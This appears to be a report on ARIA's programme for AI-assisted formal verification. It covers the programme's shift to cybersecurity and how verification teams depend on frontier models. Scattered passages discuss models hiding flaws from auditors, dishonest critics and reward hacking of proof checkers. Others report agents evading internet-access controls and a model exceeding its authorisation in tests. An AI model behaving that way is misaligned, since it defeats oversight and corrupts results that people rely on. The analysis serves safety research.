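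It should also avoid settling disagreements by vote. In the Colombian test, sending every disagreement to a person would have missed a mistake only when all 15 models gave the same wrong answer, which happened on at most 1.6% of the questions. But people would have to look at every question on which even one model differed. Two or three authors might be a better compromise for a world model, since each extra version also takes time to compare.

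Keeping AI authors near human level, as the 2024 thesis proposed, makes it harder for a model to hide a deliberate flaw from its auditors. It doesn't affect the speed of the work, and an author of ordinary ability can still misread a gauge. ARIA also has less control over the authors' ability since it gave up its own specialised AI systems, a decision it explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Anyone who uses its toolkit with a general frontier model gets the level of ability the supplier offers, although they could choose an older or smaller model as the author and keep the strongest for proofs.

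Having a second AI look for flaws is probably the most useful precaution for documents that people have to read. It worked in the audits of theorems from the Annals. Dalrymple said he had no strong objection to AI assistants helping people with specifications, but he felt strongly that automated red-teamers should try to find holes in those specifications. Even a dishonest critic's objections can help, because people can judge each one on its merits, and they have to trust the critic only when it reports that it found nothing.

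A critic's silence is weak evidence if the critic shares the author's blind spots, and on Dalrymple's own view it would mean very little from a single superintelligent critic reviewing a superintelligent author. Several critics from different suppliers, working without seeing each other's reports, would come closer to Drexler's conditions. Yudkowsky would still object, because he thought it safer to build one AI system that thinks only about a narrow engineering task than a group trained to detect each other's deceptions, which would have to become good at reasoning about deception. His advice would allow a prover that knows only mathematics but not a critic that searches a grid model for a dishonest assumption.

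### ARIA's question about 2030

Ammann's 2026 thesis assumes that AI agents can greatly improve formal methods "without needing to be blindly trusted", although the gain still depends on how aligned and reliable they are. If a model is unreliable, people have to write more of the specification themselves, read every patch closely and get second opinions, so AI saves them less. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* argues that aligning a single superintelligent AI is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, but it still calls further progress in alignment extraordinarily important, partly because better-aligned AI is more useful.

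ARIA therefore monitors whether alignment methods still work as AI becomes much more capable or changes in kind. Ammann leaves open whether the programme should assume that frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030". The programme is due to end in 2027, but she expects its most important applications to come afterwards, from other people using its tools, and those people would be relying on the models of 2030.

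If those models were no longer steerable, a programme could still run them in isolation to search for proofs of theorems that people had fixed in advance. It would be unwise to let them write the theorems. For the tank, such a model could safely look for an invariant, but people or an older model would have to read the flow records and decide whether 0.3 m a minute was the right limit.

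## If frontier progress speeds up, stalls or is withheld

Anyone using ARIA's tools in 2030 will depend on how capable frontier models are by then and whether the models' owners still sell access. ARIA has already redesigned its programme once because AI improved faster than it had planned for.

### Why ARIA gave up training its own models

The 2024 plan set aside £18m to adapt frontier models to the gatekeeper workflow. According to ARIA's funding page, up to five teams received money for three and a half months to write full proposals. One organisation would then get the whole £18m. ARIA wanted a non-profit body that would set a high standard of governance and security. It accepted applications until 1 October 2025.

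ARIA did not award the funding to any team. In an interview ARIA published on 28 November 2025, Dalrymple recalled that, around the time applications closed, he told colleagues he would probably not select a team. ARIA's chief technology officer asked whether they should stop, and the chief executive agreed in a call.

The main reason Dalrymple gave was that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, had found the same in its tests. He now expected many of the skills the workflow needs to arrive soon "by default", without ARIA paying for them, so a dedicated team would add much less than he had thought in 2024.

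He was largely right about proofs, since general models matched the specialised provers within a year. The argument is weaker for world models, because METR's measurements concern software tasks and later tests of AI-written models of systems were much less encouraging than the tests of proofs. The £18m would also have created an independent organisation with its own adapted models and its own security. That could have affected who controlled the capability, even if the capability would have existed anyway.

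### From power grids to network security

The second change came in early 2026, when Dalrymple became the programme's technical adviser and Ammann, its technical specialist since before the launch, took over as director. Kathleen Fisher, who had led the HACMS programme at DARPA, succeeded Ilan Gur as ARIA's chief executive in February, according to The Sociable's *UK ARIA announces 7 research opportunities to hack humans, nature & climate* (2026).

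ARIA then dropped the second round of funding for physical applications and refocused the money on cybersecurity. According to its programme page, the original aim had been to show companies a safer way to offer powerful AI than a general chat service. This made sense if developers were likely to keep high-risk models off the open market, because a gatekeeper would then have let people use them for particular jobs. ARIA concluded that developers were releasing these models anyway, which it called "falsifying the hypothesis".

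In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann also dropped the part of the 2024 plan in which successful demonstrations were meant to persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers. She judged timely international agreement on this to be less likely and made society's resilience the goal instead. The programme was originally meant to constrain frontier AI, but its main use of frontier AI is now to protect other systems.

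Cybersecurity suits the method better than power grids do. The ARIA call for proposals of 20 May 2026 argues that an attack made only by sending data to a computer can only make the code do something its designers did not intend. If engineers can describe all the permitted behaviour and prove that the code stays within it, the attacker has no flaw to exploit. The designers wrote the code, so nobody has to infer its rules from records, as they would for the tank's inflow. The call excludes attacks that trick staff, exploit bad settings, tamper with suppliers' products or rely on physical measurements of a machine. ARIA estimates that the remaining attacks account for 30 to 40% of the cost of cybercrime.

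One of its example projects is software that would decide which devices on a private network may see and reach which others. A proof would show that only authorised devices can ever do so, including after somebody changes a key or revokes a device. The proof would still assume that the encryption in WireGuard, a protocol for secure internet connections, works and that whoever issues the devices' identities has not made a mistake. In the November interview, Dalrymple had described a similar idea, a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now send over the internet what they once sent through dedicated wires.

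The call offered £20m. Each team building software would get about £2.5m to £3.5m, and one independent red team would get £2m to £3m to attack the results. Work runs in eight-week cycles, with six weeks for building and proving, one for the attack and one for choosing the next target. ARIA chose short cycles so that the targets can become more ambitious as the models improve. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann told applicants to use whatever AI they could get.

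Teams can budget up to £200,000 a cycle for computing. Over seven cycles that would come to £1.4m, roughly half of a typical grant, and much of it will presumably go to the companies that own the models. ARIA has therefore replaced one large payment for its own models with many smaller payments to use models owned by others.

By October 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, from software that contains AI agents to protection for code on millions of Android devices. The first cycle was due to start on 1 September, so teams on schedule had completed only one cycle by early December. ARIA has kept the call open, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists 31 October as the cut-off for the latest batch, with decisions due on 30 November. The programme ends in late 2027.

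### The bet that AI companies will train on ARIA's tools

Dalrymple also expects the AI companies to do some of the programme's work through their own training. They need hard new tasks to train their next models on, and ARIA will publish its tools and worked examples as open source. If the companies train on these, their next models will be better at using the tools.

A proof checker is an unusually good source of reward for this kind of training. If a model were rewarded for writing a tank controller that passes tests on ten recorded inflow histories, it could learn to write one that switches the pump on at the right minutes for those ten but floods the building under a different history. A proof has to cover every history, so that controller would earn no reward.

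Companies already train models on formal proofs, rewarding them when Lean accepts a proof, so that part of the bet is safe. They are less certain to adopt whatever new languages come out of ARIA's theory projects. Models can learn Lean from a large mathematics library and years of public examples, while a new language for world models would start with very few examples. ARIA will add some, because it requires its cybersecurity teams to publish every specification and proof, although they keep ownership of the software.

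The reward can also be exploited. A model makes an enormous number of attempts in training, so it could hit a soundness bug like those found in Lean in the summer of 2026 and be rewarded for proving falsehoods. If the model also writes the specifications, it can earn rewards by choosing easy ones. The companies would therefore have to decide in advance which statements the model must prove, and keep the checker well maintained.

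Dalrymple calls the arrangement a "win-win" because better models make the tools more valuable. But the tools' usefulness then depends on a decision that ARIA cannot make, and a programme set up to reduce the risks of powerful AI would be helping its suppliers build more capable models. This is defensible if the models mainly get better at proving things, but skill at long formal arguments may carry over to other tasks.

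### Limits on what faster progress can speed up

If models keep improving quickly, proofs will take little effort, and other work will limit how fast projects can go. The seL4 kernel gives a rough idea of the effect. Its team spent 2 person-years on design and writing the code and 20 on proofs and tools. If AI made the second part ten times faster, the whole project would take 4 person-years instead of 22, a 5.5-fold reduction. If AI made it a hundred times faster, the project would take 2.2 person-years, and it could not go below the 2 spent on design and code.

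AI can now write code quickly as well, so those 2 years would shrink. The remaining work would be deciding what the kernel should guarantee and checking that the specification expresses those guarantees. Ammann concedes in her letter that getting this right for a real system "remains genuinely hard".

Rapid progress also shortens the time available. The call for proposals cites Claude Opus 4.6, which found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of them serious, and Claude Mythos Preview, which found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Ammann argues that finding bugs with AI helps attackers and defenders about equally, but defenders then have to install the fixes on old systems that operators can rarely switch off.

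Faster progress could also make the tools obsolete. Coding agents ported a verified compiler to Lean in six weeks, and later ones might build most of a verification toolkit in a similar time. The reason for ending the machine-learning work could then apply to the toolkit too. ARIA's best protection is to work on things that a more capable model cannot supply alone, such as a shared format that regulators accept or evidence that auditors find mistakes when they use its interfaces. Ammann lists maintenance, standards and governance of the open-source tools among the questions she has not yet settled.

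### If progress stopped at today's models

If instead no model released after late 2026 is much better than those available now, some parts of the approach would do much better than others.

| Part of the work | With today's models | What a stall would leave missing |
|---|---|---|
| Checking proofs and certificates | Works | Nothing |
| Proving short programs correct | Works on nearly all benchmark problems | Little |
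| Verifying a new system the size of seL4 | Plausible with specialists in charge | An AI that can plan the proof and choose the definitions |
| Run-time monitors and backup controllers | Work where engineers have a model of the system | Little |
| Verifying software down to the processor | Partly possible | Formal descriptions of much of the hardware |
| World models of large physical systems | Not yet shown | AI authors that can find out how such systems behave |
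| Certificates for large neural controllers | Shown only for small systems | Methods that cope with thousands of variables |

The cybersecurity projects depend mostly on the upper rows, so they could continue with today's models. They could also improve their results without a new model. Judging by the earlier experiments with specialised provers, better search and repair tools would help far more than extra computing power.

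The row on hardware matters for security because an attacker can still target any level below the one the proof covers. ARIA notes that manufacturers usually describe their processors' instructions in prose documents hundreds of pages long, and that two chips may follow different readings of the same ambiguous passage. Researchers are also still working out how to describe the order in which processor cores see each other's changes to memory. Specialists can make progress on both problems without stronger AI, though more slowly.

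The same is true of the mathematics behind world models. ARIA's *Funded projects* listed at least eleven of the theory projects as active in September 2026, including one on supermartingale certificates, while at least seven had closed. Theory from these projects would be useful after a stall, although people might have to write by hand many of the models that ARIA had hoped AI would write.

The gatekeeper proposed in 2024 would lose the most usefulness. Its advantage over ordinary verification was that it would cover systems too complicated for people to model, but nobody has shown that today's AI can model them well enough. An operator could still use it for a warehouse, a chemical plant or a water tank, where engineers already know how to write the equations.

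A stall would also make ARIA's cancelled strand look more valuable. If general models stopped acquiring new skills by default, one of the few ways forward would be to train a model specifically for modelling or proof planning. The original £18m might not have been enough, but several research groups have trained useful small provers on modest budgets, so a smaller attempt would be realistic. ARIA's programme ends in 2027, which leaves little time for one, although Ammann is considering a further call for applications that year.

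A stall would at least limit the bugs that attackers can find, because they use the same models as everyone else. In otherwise unchanged software, the bugs that a fixed set of models can find would gradually run out as defenders fixed them. Verification teams would then have time to work through older systems, starting with the most widely used.

### When the owner withholds a model

Developers withheld or delayed models in several ways in 2026, and each would have affected a verification team differently.

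In June Anthropic released its strongest models to date in two versions. According to IBTimes UK's *The Other Half of the AI Boom*, the public version, Claude Fable 5, has safeguards that limit it in areas such as cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 went only to a small, vetted group of cyber-defenders and government agencies. This qualifies ARIA's claim that developers no longer keep high-risk models off the open market.

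The restriction seems to have mattered little to people writing proofs. Ganguly and colleagues used Fable 5 to prove thousands of statements about software. ARIA's red team, whose job is to break into systems, is in a harder position. If it does not belong to the vetted group, it has to attack with a weaker tool than some real attackers may eventually have. A failed attack would then be weaker evidence that the verified system is secure, and teams might not notice gaps in their threat model.

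OpenAI twice paused work on its most capable models. In August it announced that it had stopped part of their training for two weeks, following the break-in by agents it was testing. This kind of pause delays the next model but leaves the current one on sale, so it would not have affected verification teams at the time. The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, in which an agent got around controls on its internet access during training. OpenAI said it would also suspend evaluations of these models and any runs in which they used tools. The press understood this to apply to training. If it had also applied to customers, it would have stopped most of the proof agents described earlier, because they use tools to run Lean and read its error messages. Teams could still have used the models to write proofs, but the models could not have tested them.

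On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had sometimes gone beyond what it was authorised to do. A team that had planned its next target around Astra would have had to choose an easier target, but its existing work would have been unaffected.

This case is frustrating for advocates of verified AI because their approach was designed for it. A model that oversteps its authority could still search for proofs in isolation, but only its owner can set this up, either by running the isolated computer or by sharing the model's parameters. An owner that has just found its safeguards inadequate has little reason to do either for an outside team.

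The fourth case concerned a single customer, the widely used coding tool Cursor. On 28 August, after SpaceX bought the company that makes Cursor, OpenAI said it intended to end the tool's access to its models on 12 November. A team that reached its prover through Cursor could have lost it because of a takeover unrelated to verification. The 11 weeks' notice was longer than one of ARIA's cycles, so the team would have had time to finish its current target and move to another tool. A hospital or grid operator that needed an urgent correction to a verified controller could not rely on so much notice.

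The UK government is paying for some protection against such events. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* announced the first contracts under a £180m scheme to buy from British AI companies on 2 December 2026. LBC's *British AI firms handed first contracts in £180m government scheme* reports that Arondite will get £3.1m for software that lets the Ministry of Defence change AI suppliers without replacing the systems underneath. Doubleword will get £2m to help the government run leading models on computers in the UK.

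Neither contract is for verification, but a programme could copy from both. Switching suppliers is harder for world models and specifications than for proofs, because auditors would have to learn how the new supplier's model tends to write them and measure its error rate again. Running a model on local computers protects against a sudden loss of access only if the owner cannot withdraw the licence, which in practice favours open-weight models. A team that fell back on an open-weight model would lose some months of progress, and more on long proofs.

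### Proofs last, but systems change

A checked proof remains valid even if the company that owns the prover closes. Anyone with the statement of the theorem about the tank, the exported proof and a checker could still confirm it. Because ARIA's cybersecurity teams must publish their specifications and proofs, another team could take over a project whose original developers had lost their model or their funding.

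The theorem covers only the controller and world model it describes. Suppose the council paves a car park next to the tank, and the largest inflow rises from 0.3 to 0.4 m a minute. The old proof no longer covers the real tank, but a new one is easy to find by raising the invariant from 8.3 m to 8.4 m, because the pump still removes more water than comes in. The laborious part is noticing the car park and measuring the new inflow, and losing access to a frontier model would not make that harder.

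Larger systems need many new proofs. If each monthly update to a verified system with 1,000 lemmas broke 5% of them, 600 lemmas a year would need repair. A prover that repaired 99% of these would leave 6 for people to repair, while one that repaired 87% would leave 78. At two days per lemma, the yearly work for people would rise from 12 days to 156. The 99% and 87% rates come from the ProofBench scores of the best closed models and the open-weight Kimi K3, respectively. Repairing a lemma is often easier than proving a new theorem, so the real gap may be smaller. On these assumptions, losing the closed supplier would mean much more work for people but would not leave the system unverified.

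The damage is greater if the people who understood the proof have left. The seL4 team spent a person-year updating its proofs after adding one feature, but that team had written the proofs. Few people may understand several hundred thousand lines of proof that agents wrote in a few weeks. A programme that lost its prover could keep running the old version, or it could change the software and give up the guarantee. Keeping the old version is reasonable for a pump controller but much riskier for an internet-facing program, because the unverified code around it will need security updates, and some of these may change something the proof relies on.

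Demand for new proofs would keep growing if only the strongest provers were withheld, because weaker models already write code faster than people can verify it. The bioinformatics toolkit that Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote had 16,000 lines. At seL4's ratio of 23 lines of proof to each line of code, verifying it to the same depth would take about 368,000 lines of proof. Most software does not need such depth, and HACMS showed that a small verified component can protect a large unverified one. Choosing which components to verify would therefore matter more if strong provers were scarce.

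Teams can test in advance how badly losing their closed models would hurt them. At the end of each eight-week cycle, a team could switch those models off for a day, make a small change to its software and have an open model repair the proofs. People would have to repair any lemmas the open model couldn't if the supplier withdrew, and the team would learn this while it still had time to simplify the proof or train someone to maintain it.
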